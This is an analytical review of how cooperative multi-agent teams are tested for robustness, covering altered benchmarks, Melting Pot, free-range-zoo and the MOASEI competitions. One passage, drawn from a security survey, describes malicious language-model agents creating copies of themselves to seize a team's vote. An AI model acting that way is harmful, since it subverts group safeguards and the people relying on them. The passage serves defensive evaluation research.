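Recent work mostly fits the premise that researchers alter existing benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested their axiomatic framework, which is explicitly about open systems, on a Multi-Particle chase with three pursuers and on four SMAC battles. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMAC, SMACv2 and Level-Based Foraging. *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (2026) builds its task sequences from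 the same family of games and from multi-agent MuJoCo.

The SMAC benchmark has been revised several times, each time to fix a fault that researchers had found in an earlier version. According to *HLSMAC* (2025), SMACv2 randomised the battles, and SMAC-Hard then varied the enemy's strategy because algorithms had learned to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed opponent.

There are exceptions. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in environments designed for agents and tasks that come and go, and *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) presents a new benchmark as open-ended. These examples suggest that altered benchmarks are the norm, but they are not a systematic count.

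The closest thing to a count comes from *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 44 works whose main contribution was to evaluate the security of teams of language models. Team membership was fixed in 42 of them. The other two let agents create further agents, within limits and under a single administrator. This is good evidence that testers rarely let a team's membership change. It is weaker evidence for the premise, because the review covers resistance to attacks more than robustness in general, and a test can have fixed membership without being an alteration of an older benchmark.

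### Narrow ranges and bounded deployments

Tests that vary both the partner and the task are still uncommon. Of the seven benchmarks and datasets that Jing and colleagues compare, only their own and Melting Pot 2.0 explicitly support both unseen partners and unseen tasks or layouts. Melting Pot 2.0 pairs agents with unfamiliar partners in more than 250 scenarios. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that there are over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, and that almost all of them concentrate on varying the partner.

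Generated tasks cover a wider range, but that range is still limited because even a huge number of tasks can come from a short list of components. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, partly because the tasks were not rich enough. POET, which evolves terrains together with the agents that cross them, would stop producing anything new once its agents could cross every terrain its settings can describe.

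However, a buyer may only need a system that handles a limited range of changes. Suppose a company runs a warehouse that is closed to the public, buys all its robots from one supplier and changes the floor plan only at night. If the company can list the robot models, layouts and likely faults, a tester can alter a benchmark to cover them. Such a warehouse is open but not open-ended, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

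Changes that the agents themselves cause are harder to list. Simmons and colleagues cite studies of people and machines sharing control of a task, in which operators who distrusted the agent or found it tiring to predict took over so much of the work that there was hardly a team left. An agent that behaves oddly can change its partner's behaviour, which then puts the agent in situations it would not otherwise have met. Simmons and colleagues' landing game prevents such takeovers by giving each partner separate controls. Jing and colleagues prevent a different kind of feedback by keeping each partner's policy fixed. Both restrictions make the results easier to interpret but leave out part of what the premise describes.

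Language-model agents can also change who is on the team. Suppose a voting rule works as long as fewer than a third of the members are malicious. A team of ten with three malicious agents is safe. But if each of the three creates two more like itself, nine of the sixteen members are malicious and they control the vote. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of robustness to a given share of malicious agents is incomplete unless it specifies who can join and how new agents gain trust.

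### Whether success carries over

Some evidence supports the premise that success under one kind of change is weak evidence of success under another. Li and colleagues found that robustness carried over less well between types of disturbance than within a single type. But Jha and colleagues found that self-play in varied kitchens also improved play with new partners.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* tests the question more directly. Its small foraging game has two goals, and the two agents score only if both reach the same one and stay there. The researchers tried every combination of familiar or new partners with familiar or new goal positions. Agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play in one setting did well there but failed when the goals moved. Fictitious co-play had prepared its agents for new partners, but this did not help them find goals in new positions.

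Agents trained by self-play with varied goals coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the goals were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the paper's method, CECP. CECP first trains a population of partners, then trains a new agent with them, using varied environments in both stages.

Agents trained in varied environments can apparently still develop conventions. The researchers put several agents trained by self-play in varied kitchens in the same position in Counter Circuit, holding an onion just below a pot. Some preferred to move left and others to move up towards the pot.

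CECP also worked with people, scoring highest of six kinds of agent when 73 participants played with them in two standard kitchens it had not trained in. Jha and colleagues had tried without success to vary kitchens and partners together. CECP adds a component that learns to predict what will happen next, which requires anticipating the partner, and removing it clearly lowered cross-play scores. But CECP uses Jha and colleagues' kitchen generator, which reuses the walls of the standard kitchens, so the floor plans in the human study were probably more familiar to CECP than they seem.

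You et al. likewise tested their agents with 20 people in five kitchens that were new to the agents. Their method did best in every kitchen except the hardest.

The phrase "says little" therefore makes the premise too strong. Training for one kind of change sometimes helps with another, but not reliably enough for a tester to skip the second test. The weaker premise still supports the conclusion that good scores do not establish robustness, but it also implies that they are some evidence of it.

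### Several changes at once

Even a team that passes a separate test for each kind of change may fail when the changes coincide. Let $S_{00}$ be its score with a familiar partner and layout, $S_{10}$ with only a new partner, $S_{01}$ with only a new layout, and $S_{11}$ with both. The interaction between the two changes is

$$I = S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00}.$$

Suppose a team scores 100 in its original setting, 80 with a new partner and 70 in a new layout. If the losses added up, it would score 50 with both changes. If it scores 20 instead, then $I = 20 - 80 - 70 + 100 = -30$, a further loss of 30 points that testing each change separately would not reveal. The formula can mislead when a score is already at its minimum. A team that scores zero in every new layout can't score lower with a new partner, so $I$ is positive even though the team has failed.

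The broadest combined test so far is a robot chase in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026). Three drones pursue two evaders that fly twice as fast, so the pursuers have to corner them. The training method, HOLA, keeps adding agents to a population and makes each newcomer practise mostly with those that cooperate poorly. It also varies the layout and the number of pursuers. In the test, the agent joined two partners drawn from four it had not trained with.

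With new partners alone, HOLA succeeded in 82% of episodes, fictitious co-play (FCP) in 72% and MAPPO in no more than 40%. The researchers then changed the layout as well:

| Method | Successes in 150 episodes | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLA | 66 | 44.0% | 54.7% |
| Population-based training | 64 | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| FCP | 60 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Self-play | 60 | 40.0% | 58.0% |
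| MEP | 54 | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| MAPPO | 53 | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| DACOOP-A | 38 | 25.3% | 70.0% |

HOLA's lead over MAPPO shrank from at least 42 points to 9, and only two episodes separate HOLA from population-based training. With 150 episodes, each success rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test hardly distinguishes the top six methods, whereas the results with new partners would have led a reader to expect a clear winner.

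HOLA's collision rate rose from 13.7% to 54.7%. In the new layouts, successes and collisions together account for at least 95% of episodes for every method, so nearly every failure was a crash. If most of these crashes were into obstacles, the drop in performance reflects poor flying more than poor teamwork. Running the same agents with familiar partners in the new layouts would help settle this by supplying the missing score $S_{01}$.

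Another test let pursuers join and leave during the episode. With new partners and new layouts, HOLA captured about 85% of the evaders, self-play 73% and population-based training less than 40%. Self-play and population-based training had performed almost equally when the team was fixed. On four-legged robots, MAPPO came closest to HOLA, although it had been near the bottom in the fixed-team test. The ranking of the methods thus seems to depend on which changes a test combines.

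But the two tests differ in their measures and layouts as well as in team size. HOLA scored 44% with fixed teams and 85% with changing ones, and the different measures and layouts are a likelier explanation than the changes in teammates. In the test with changing teams, familiar layouts had one obstacle and new ones had three, and most methods did better in the new layouts. The researchers think the extra obstacles made it easier to corner an evader. They compare fixed and changing teams to isolate the effect of team size, but the different measures and layouts make that impossible.

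The experiment shows that a broad test can be hard to interpret as well as to pass. It covers only one task. The policies ran on real drones and four-legged robots without further training, but in small arenas where cameras tracked every robot.

### Whether rankings carry over

A buyer who only has to choose between two teams doesn't need to know how well either will do in the warehouse. It is enough if the team with the better test score is also the better team there. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, call this predictive validity: the correlation between how systems rank in a test and how they rank outside it. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $n$ systems have no tied ranks and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of system $i$, then

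$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical orders give 1, and reversed orders give −1. With five systems, swapping two neighbours gives $1 - 6\cdot 2/120 = 0.9$.

Patel and colleagues report results from a 149-team competition for language-model agents that do industrial maintenance. In the planning track, the correlation between the public ranking and the ranking on hidden tasks was 0.69 for 20 teams, but those teams had only eight distinct public scores, so many were tied. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the plausible range runs from −0.64 to 0.45. Across six other agent benchmarks, the correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

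*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looks more encouraging. In eight benchmarks, a subset of the tasks predicted the agents' ranking with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, even when it predicted their scores poorly. The two findings are compatible because this one concerns an agent's rank on the rest of the same benchmark, and the ranking can still change on a different benchmark.

The choice of tasks can also change which method performs best. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares methods for training single agents on 57 datasets. In 24.7% of ten-dataset subsets, the best method differed from the best across all 57. With 20 datasets, the share fell to 15.5%. Many Overcooked studies use five kitchens or fewer, so using a few different kitchens could plausibly change their results too.

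There is much less evidence for cooperative agents. In *ZSC-Eval*, by Wang and colleagues, some sets of artificial partners reproduced the ranking obtained with people better than others did. *ZSC-Eval* also ranked seven methods in a football game and reported an order similar to the one in Overcooked. However, five of the methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81 of the best response's score, with overlapping margins of error. The clearest agreement between the two games is that self-play came last, scoring 0.20 in football.

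None of these studies compares rankings on altered benchmarks with rankings in an open-ended deployment. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim that a score does not establish robustness than it would be as a claim that altered benchmarks cannot identify the better of two methods. Patel and colleagues suggest ranking systems on all but one part of a benchmark, testing the ranking on the part left out, and repeating this for every part. This check would suit cooperative agents, with kinds of change as the parts. For instance, a tester could rank teams under new partners and new limits, then check whether the order holds in new layouts.

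### The case for altered benchmarks

The best reason to alter a benchmark is that it lets testers isolate the cause of a change in score. If a tester replaces one cook and leaves the kitchen, the recipe and the other cook alone, a drop in the score must come from the replacement. Jing and colleagues argue that without such controlled variation, a score does not separate skill at the task from habits that suit particular partners. The drone tests lacked this control, so several explanations fit their results. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore examines which controlled changes each benchmark supports.

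Experimental control helps only if researchers use it, though. Yang and colleagues found 21 works on attacks that might also succeed against a single agent. Only six compared the team with a single agent, so the other 15 could not show whether teamwork had made the problem worse.

Failures on altered benchmarks are also more informative than successes. A team that collapses when one partner passes on the other side is unlikely to manage when the partner, the building and the rules all change. Exceptions are possible, such as when new obstacles make a chase easier. But the argument concerns only good scores, so bad ones can still be used to screen out fragile teams before a harder test.

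Altering a familiar benchmark also makes results easier to compare. The benchmark comes with published results for many methods, and its unaltered version provides a baseline. A new testbed has neither at first, so nobody knows whether a score of 60 is good.

Altered benchmarks mainly save the work of designing a new world and checking that it tests what it should. They can also be much faster than testing with people, but so can a purpose-built testbed, because the speed comes from simulation. The 73 people in the CECP study each played a 200-step game with each of six agents, about 88,000 steps in total. The simulator that trained the agents runs about 30,000 steps per second, so it could get through the same amount of play in about three seconds. Some established benchmarks are slower, and *Multi-Agent Craftax* describes SMAC, Hanabi and Level-Based Foraging as generally slow to run.

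### Whether every runnable test is closed

Someone could object that the argument applies to every test a computer can run. The program fixes everything that can happen in such a test, so no test would be open-ended, and a purpose-built testbed would be no better than an altered benchmark.

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer and to how long that observer watches. They call a system finitely open-ended if it stays novel and learnable up to some time limit. They estimate that, to a human observer, AdA's training was open-ended for about a month. So for as long as it lasts, a robustness test only has to keep producing situations that the team's trainers did not list.

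Long episodes can help because early decisions have time to affect what the agents face later. A successful run of *Multi-Agent Craftax* takes tens of thousands of steps, whereas episodes in the older benchmarks it discusses commonly last fewer than a thousand. But length alone is not enough, since a team could spend 50,000 steps repeating one task, such as making onion soup, without meeting anything new.

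Secrecy matters at least as much. If one group trains the team and another designs the test, the test's program can contain a complete list of events that the trainers have never seen. SMAC-Hard takes this approach with its black-box testing. The trainers can still guess the events, and they have a good chance of guessing right if the test keeps the same actions and objects. Once the test is public, they can train on it.

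This answer also weakens the contrast that Yuan and colleagues draw. An undisclosed change to Overcooked, such as an added oven, could surprise a team more than a purpose-built testbed whose events are all documented. A test's value depends on how much it contains that the trainers did not prepare for, and how closely it resembles what the team will meet in use. A tester can change both in an old benchmark, but only as far as its rules and software allow.

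## Testbeds built for openness

Designers of a purpose-built testbed can build in arriving agents, new tasks and changing equipment from the start, without having to work around old rules and software. They still have to choose which changes to include and whether to test them one at a time or together.

### Why test each kind of change separately

Imagine a fire service choosing between two crews that took four tests:

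| | New partners | Robots leaving | New tasks | Tighter limits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crew A** | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| **Crew B** | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The averages are equal, and crew A would score higher if the only test were with new partners. But if the service's robots drive off to refill every few minutes, crew B is a much better choice. Crew A's designers can also see from the separate scores what to fix. A suite of tests has these advantages only if people look at the separate scores, because an average can hide the same weakness that a single test would miss.

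Something like this may have happened in a 2023 contest on Melting Pot, a suite of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the organisers scored the final entries in 51 scenarios that they had held back. They had also marked which of 16 demands each scenario makes on an agent, such as following a convention or returning a favour. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used seven of these demands to estimate what each entry was good at. Their model predicts the score in scenario $i$ as

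$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{i,j}, \qquad \lambda_{i,j} = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if scenario } i \text{ makes demand } j,\\ \rho & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet demand $j$, and $\rho$ is its "base chance" of success when a demand is absent. Because the model multiplies abilities, one can't make up for the lack of another. Abilities of 0.9 and 0.2 contribute $0.9 \cdot 0.2 = 0.18$ to a scenario that needs both.

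Some low-scoring entries were better than some high-scoring ones at following conventions and reciprocity. The high scorers stood out instead for their base chance. Tešić and colleagues infer that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation.

The formula makes this weaker evidence than it seems. A scenario with one of the seven demands has a predicted score of $\theta_j \rho^6$, so the base chance $\rho$ affects nearly every scenario, and an entry that does well overall will tend to get a high $\rho$. The winning entry also used rules written by hand for each game, which is a more direct sign of trouble.

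Three of the 16 labelled demands (choosing a partner, time pressure and ostracism) always occurred in the same scenarios, so no analysis of the scores could separate their effects. Testing demands separately requires scenarios in which they vary independently.

### The eleven aspects

Yuan and colleagues propose test environments that evaluate eleven aspects, which are the eleven lines of research in their survey:

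| Aspect | What it varies |
|---|---|
| Robust cooperation | Noise, faults or attacks |
| Policy transfer and generalisation | The task |
| Continual cooperation | The task, again and again |
| Ad hoc teamwork | The teammates of one agent |
| Zero-shot or few-shot coordination | The teammates |
| Human-AI coordination | The teammates, who are people |
| Constrained or multi-objective cooperation | The limits or goals, if they change after training |
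| Risk-sensitive learning | How much weight rare, bad outcomes get |
| Offline learning | The source of the training data |
| Evolutionary methods | The training algorithm |
| Cooperative large language models | The kind of model |

The last four are not changes that a team has to cope with. Offline learning means learning from recorded games without playing new ones, and evolutionary methods improve a population of policies by mutation and selection. A team trained either way can take the same test as any other team. If it fails, the tester needs to know whether the teammate, the task or the constraint was the cause, and naming the training method doesn't answer that.

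The aspects also overlap, since three of them vary the teammates. The survey lists two training methods, ROMANCE and MA3C, under both evolutionary methods and robustness because they evolve attackers to train a robust team. Equipment that wears out has no row of its own.

The proposal makes more sense as a list of research that a testbed should support than as a list of changes to test. For example, a testbed could supply recorded games for offline learning. But Yuan and colleagues give the proposal one sentence and don't say how to test each aspect. Their table yields only about four changes to test: disturbances, teammates, tasks and constraints.

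### Three worlds that change

The nearest thing to such a testbed is free-range-zoo, an open-source set of three simulated worlds. Patino (2026) presents the software in a thesis and describes it as a response to training frameworks built for closed environments.

| | Wildfire | Cybersecurity | Ride-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | Robots leave to refill, fires start and spread, equipment can wear out | Attackers and defenders lose access to the network and return | Passengers appear |
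| **What an agent can do** | Fight a nearby fire or wait | Defenders move, patch a node, monitor the network or wait | Accept, pick up or drop off a passenger, or wait |
| **What it sees** | Its own equipment, every fire, the other robots' positions | The other agents' power, and the state of the network only after monitoring it | Other cars and how many passengers they have, but not where those passengers are going |
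| **How it scores** | Points for putting out fires, minus 1 for each that burns out | Between 4 and −8 per node at every step, with more weight on well-connected nodes | Fares, minus penalties for passengers who wait |

In the wildfire world, putting out a fire that needs $n$ robots earns $2^n$ points, and the episode ends as soon as nothing is burning. This could reward a crew for being slow. Two robots that put out a two-robot fire at once earn 4 points, but if they first let it spread to a second square with the same requirement, they can earn 8, 4 for each square. The software's optional reward for ending the episode could correct this, but it is zero by default.

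According to free-range-zoo's *Wildfire* page, a robot's equipment can degrade with use and may change when the robot refills. The equipment's condition affects the robot's tank capacity, power and range. For example, two robots of power 1 can put out a fire that requires a power of 2, but if wear reduces one robot's power to 0.5, they need a third robot. By default, free-range-zoo hides each robot's equipment from the others, so the partner has to infer the loss of power from the fire.

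The tester can switch off each of these changes. If suppressant never runs out, no robot has to leave to refill. If fires neither spread nor ignite, no new tasks appear. Wear can be switched off by setting its probability to zero. This gives $2^3 = 8$ versions of the same world, from completely closed to open in all three ways, and comparing them would show how much each kind of openness reduces a team's performance.

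In the other two worlds, the changes don't depend on what the agents do. In one, free-range-zoo gives each attacker and defender its own probability of leaving and of returning. In the other, passengers appear according to a schedule that lists each one's arrival time, starting location, destination and fare.

### The 2025 competition

The three worlds are the basis of MOASEI, the Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative, which has held two competitions. Each world had its own track, with agent openness in cybersecurity, task openness in ride-sharing and both in wildfire. Because the tracks are different games, comparing their scores can't show which form of openness is harder.

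Comparisons within a track can be more useful. MOASEI's *About the Competition* describes three ride-sharing settings with 12 passengers each, of whom 1, 6 or 11 appear after the start. The settings are designed to differ only in the share of late arrivals, although the passengers' routes and fares are random. However, nobody entered that track.

Eleven teams registered in 2025 and four submitted entries, three for wildfire and one for cybersecurity. Patino and colleagues ran each wildfire policy 256 times and report these average rewards:

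| Policy | Slow new fires | Fast new fires | Fast new fires, no robots at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tehran (convolutional network) | 5.27 | 6.53 | −0.39 | 11.41 |
| Markov Mayhem (graph network) | 5.18 | 6.48 | −0.30 | 11.36 |
| Rule: fight the smallest fire | 5.23 | 6.46 | −0.34 | 11.35 |
| BIT Student (language model revises a policy) | 3.75 | 3.97 | crashed | 7.71 |
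| Rule: fight the largest fire | 4.52 | 3.26 | −2.80 | 4.98 |
| Random actions | −1.23 | −2.38 | −4.27 | −7.88 |

The two best entries did no better than the rule of fighting the smallest fire. The two entries and the rule all fought on 71% to 72% of occasions in the first setting and 46% to 47% in the third, so the networks may have learned something close to the rule. Without an estimate of the best possible score, we can't tell whether all three were near the maximum or far below it.

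According to the organisers, the first two settings differ only in how fast new fires start. Faster starts alone raised the smallest-fire rule's score, because there were more fires to score from, but lowered the largest-fire rule's score. The third setting also starts with more fires and no robots, so the fall in scores there has several possible causes.

It is unclear how new these settings were to the entrants. Patino and colleagues call them held out, but MOASEI published descriptions of settings with the same labels.

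In cybersecurity, the entry from Zana Cyber earned about 10% more than the best simple rule, which was not a statistically significant difference, but it behaved quite differently. It monitored the network on 7.9% of its turns, compared with 2.8% for the rules, and patched nodes about 60% as often. Gathering more information before acting makes sense here because agents can't see damage without looking for it.

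In each setting, MOASEI gave $n$ points to the best of $n$ entries, $n-1$ to the second and so on. On reward alone, Tehran would get $3+3+2 = 8$ points and Markov Mayhem $2+2+3 = 7$, but the reward margins were 0.09 or less and could easily be due to chance. The organisers sensibly named both as winners.

### The 2026 competition

In 2026, eight teams registered and only one, called DLC, submitted an entry. It entered the ride-sharing track with a planner that works out routes for all the cars and revises them when a new passenger appears. Patino and colleagues compared it with simple rules over 213 episodes:

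| Policy | Completed rides | Average wait | Average ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, may pool passengers | 15.38 | 25.48 | 12.14 |
| Greedy, one passenger at a time | 14.54 | 30.04 | 12.07 |
| DLC | 13.62 | 24.13 | 34.87 |
| First come, first served, one at a time | 10.80 | 39.72 | 14.21 |
| Random actions | 7.40 | 31.28 | 48.55 |

The greedy rules act on the passenger whose trip requires the least driving. DLC's passengers waited slightly less than those of the best greedy rule, but then rode almost three times as long. A trip took 59.0 time steps from request to arrival with DLC and 37.6 with the best greedy rule.

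Patino and colleagues suggest that DLC took longer routes to complete more trips. That could explain its results against the first-come rule, but not against the greedy rules, which completed more trips with much shorter rides. They also describe DLC's performance as stable because it completed between 13.1 and 14.9 rides in every setting. But the number of passengers differed between settings, so a steady count doesn't mean DLC served a steady share of them.

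The greedy rule that can pool passengers finished the most tasks. This is surprising because free-range-zoo's *Baselines* page describes it as an example of inefficient pooling that often switches between tasks without finishing many.

The organisers put the changing tank capacities and firefighting ranges into a bonus wildfire track, the only one with all three forms of openness. A robot whose range shrinks can lose access to a fire it was already fighting, and one with a smaller tank has to leave sooner. Nobody entered the track, so there are no competition results for it.

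### Melting Pot

Melting Pot covers one kind of change, unfamiliar co-players, much more broadly. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) bases its test scenarios on more than 50 games. Agents can train in a game without limit, so its map and rules are already familiar when the test begins. The test then mixes them with a "background population" of agents they have never encountered. The agents under test are the majority in resident mode, where they have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents, and the minority in visitor mode, where they may have to adopt the background population's conventions.

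Most of the games have mixed motives, meaning the players' interests only partly agree. In one, 16 players harvest red, green and blue berries, and each player gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability $5 \times 10^{-6}\, b$, where $b$ is the number of berry plants of that colour. The 348 plants start with 116 of each colour.

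| Plants | Ripe berries per step, if all start unripe | Average value to a player who prefers red | Total value per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| All green | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| All red | 0.61 | 2 | 1.21 |

All players gain from agreeing on a colour, even those who prefer another one, but the two groups disagree about which to choose. Each player would also rather eat berries than spend time replanting them. In one visitor scenario, four agents that prefer red join twelve that plant green. The four do best by going along with green, a choice that a team trained only on a shared reward would never have faced.

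The main score is the average return of the agents under test, which leaves out any harm they do to the background population. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how that population fares. This would add little in a team with one shared reward, but it is useful when testing a delivery robot that works among other companies' robots.

Melting Pot and free-range-zoo test mostly different things. Melting Pot keeps the map and rules familiar and has no separate test of robots that break down. In MOASEI's wildfire track, one entrant supplies the policy for every robot, so there are no unfamiliar partners. A team would need to take both tests to cover unfamiliar partners and breakdowns, and neither includes a changing constraint, such as a limit that tightens.

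Researchers can also use only part of a broad suite. *CoDreamer* (2024) trained and scored agents on four Melting Pot tasks but left out the test scenarios, and added up the players' rewards to make the games fully cooperative. This was reasonable for a study of communication, but the Melting Pot scores don't show how well the agents work with unfamiliar partners.

### What it costs to combine changes

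Suppose a tester wants to cover the four kinds of change that remain from the eleven aspects, with three levels of each:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teammates** | Familiar | New | Join and leave |
| **Task** | Known layout | New layout | New orders during the episode |
| **Limit** | As in training | Tighter from the start | Tightened midway |
| **Disturbance** | None | Noisy cameras | Faulty actions |

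There are $3^4 = 81$ combinations. If each needs 256 runs, as in the 2025 competition, every team needs 20,736 runs. With all eleven aspects at three levels, there would be $3^{11} = 177{,}147$ combinations.

Nine tests are enough to include every pair of levels from any two aspects:

| Test | Teammates | Task | Limit | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
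| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Test 4, for instance, combines new teammates with noisy cameras, and test 5 combines a new layout with a limit that tightens midway. Covering every pair of levels takes at least nine tests, because any two aspects have $3 \cdot 3 = 9$ pairs and each test can include only one of them.

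The nine tests include only 36 of the 108 possible triples. New teammates, a new layout and a limit that is tighter from the start never occur together. A crew might handle any two of these changes by using extra water while it learns, and fail only when it has to learn about both the new teammates and the new layout with little water to spare.

Pairwise tests also make it hard to locate the cause of a failure, because every test except test 1 changes three things at once. If a crew fails test 5, the cause could be the new teammates, the new layout, the tightening limit or some combination. If the losses simply add up, the nine scores are just enough to estimate one baseline and two effects for each of the four aspects, since $1 + 4 \cdot 2 = 9$, but that leaves no scores to check whether the losses do add up.

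Changing one thing at a time also takes nine tests, including the baseline. These tests locate the cause of a failure but never combine two changes. Since both sets include the baseline, a tester can run both with 17 tests. It makes sense to test a fragile team on the single changes first, because if it scores near zero in all the combined tests, the tester learns little about why. Testing every pair of changes separately would add 24 tests to the baseline and single changes, for a total of 33.

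Even all 81 tests would cover only the levels the tester chose and would leave out the order of events, such as whether a new partner arrives before or after the limit tightens.

### Uptake, baselines and scores

The most obvious objection to MOASEI is that few people have used it. Five entries in two years have barely tested its design. Heavy use exposes a benchmark's faults, as it did with SMAC, where researchers eventually found that teams could win battles without observing the battlefield. A purpose-built suite can draw more interest, since the contest on Melting Pot attracted 23 teams. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) covers a later contest that applied the same idea to agents built on language models.

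The organisers took the 2025 turnout as a sign of strong interest. They were more cautious after 2026, and Patino and colleagues accept that a single entry can't support broad conclusions about which methods work. They plan clearer examples, starter policies and better documentation for the bonus track. Publicity may matter too. *Invitation to the Multiagent Decision Making MOASEI'2026 Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Eck, 2026) went to researchers on a mailing list less than seven weeks before the entry deadline and didn't mention the bonus track.

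MOASEI also has weak baselines. They are simple rules, so beating them would prove little, though no entry has yet clearly done so on the main measures. Learning can still help in the wildfire world. In PLATO's wildfire tests, the learned policy clearly beat the best simple rule when new fires could ignite. MOASEI's organisers promise to publish their baselines and random seeds, which will make results easier to reproduce but won't make the baselines harder to beat.

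The ride-sharing evaluation could be improved fairly easily. Because the passenger schedule is fixed in advance, a planner given the full schedule could estimate the best possible result. Comparing it with a second planner, given each passenger's details only on arrival, would show how much of the shortfall comes from not knowing which passengers will arrive later.

People also design every change by hand, and even a testbed made for openness contains only what its program allows. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) partly automates this work by using reinforcement learning to produce the test partners for about 85 scenarios. Its researchers expect better learning methods to supply better partners over time. Someone still has to decide what the partners should be like, though. For one game, Agapiou and colleagues scripted a partner that cleans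 only when others are cleaning.

MOASEI keeps some settings and random seeds secret until the competition is over so that entrants cannot memorise them, though the public documentation lists everything that can vary. In 2025, Patino and colleagues proposed a more promising plan, which was to let ride-sharing entries compete for the same passengers. Each entry would then face behaviour that no organiser had designed. This was not possible in 2026 because there was only one entrant.

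Finally, scores are hard to compare across domains. The winning totals in 2025 were 11.41 for wildfire and 1,516 for cybersecurity, and the two have no common unit. Awarding points by place avoids this problem, but the points then depend on who else enters. MOASEI kept this system in 2026, when the only entrant was guaranteed first place.

Melting Pot rescales each score so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1:

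$$\text{score} = \frac{x - x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{worst}}}.$$

Agapiou and colleagues point out that this scoring can mislead. In a game called Coins, random actions earn a large negative return. An agent that earns 0 scores $100/105 \approx 0.95$ if the worst return is −100 and the best is 5. Every trained method therefore looked good in Coins, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the agent that acted at random did best because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners.

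For ride-sharing, the organisers want a published formula that combines completed rides, waiting time, riding time and fares. Entrants would know what to aim for, but the weights can decide the winner. DLC completed 1.76 fewer rides than the best greedy rule, and its passengers waited 1.35 steps less. Even if riding time and fares were ignored, DLC would win only if cutting the average wait by one step were worth more than 1.3 completed rides. If a step of riding counted as much as a step of waiting, no choice of weights for completed rides, waiting time and riding time would put DLC ahead.
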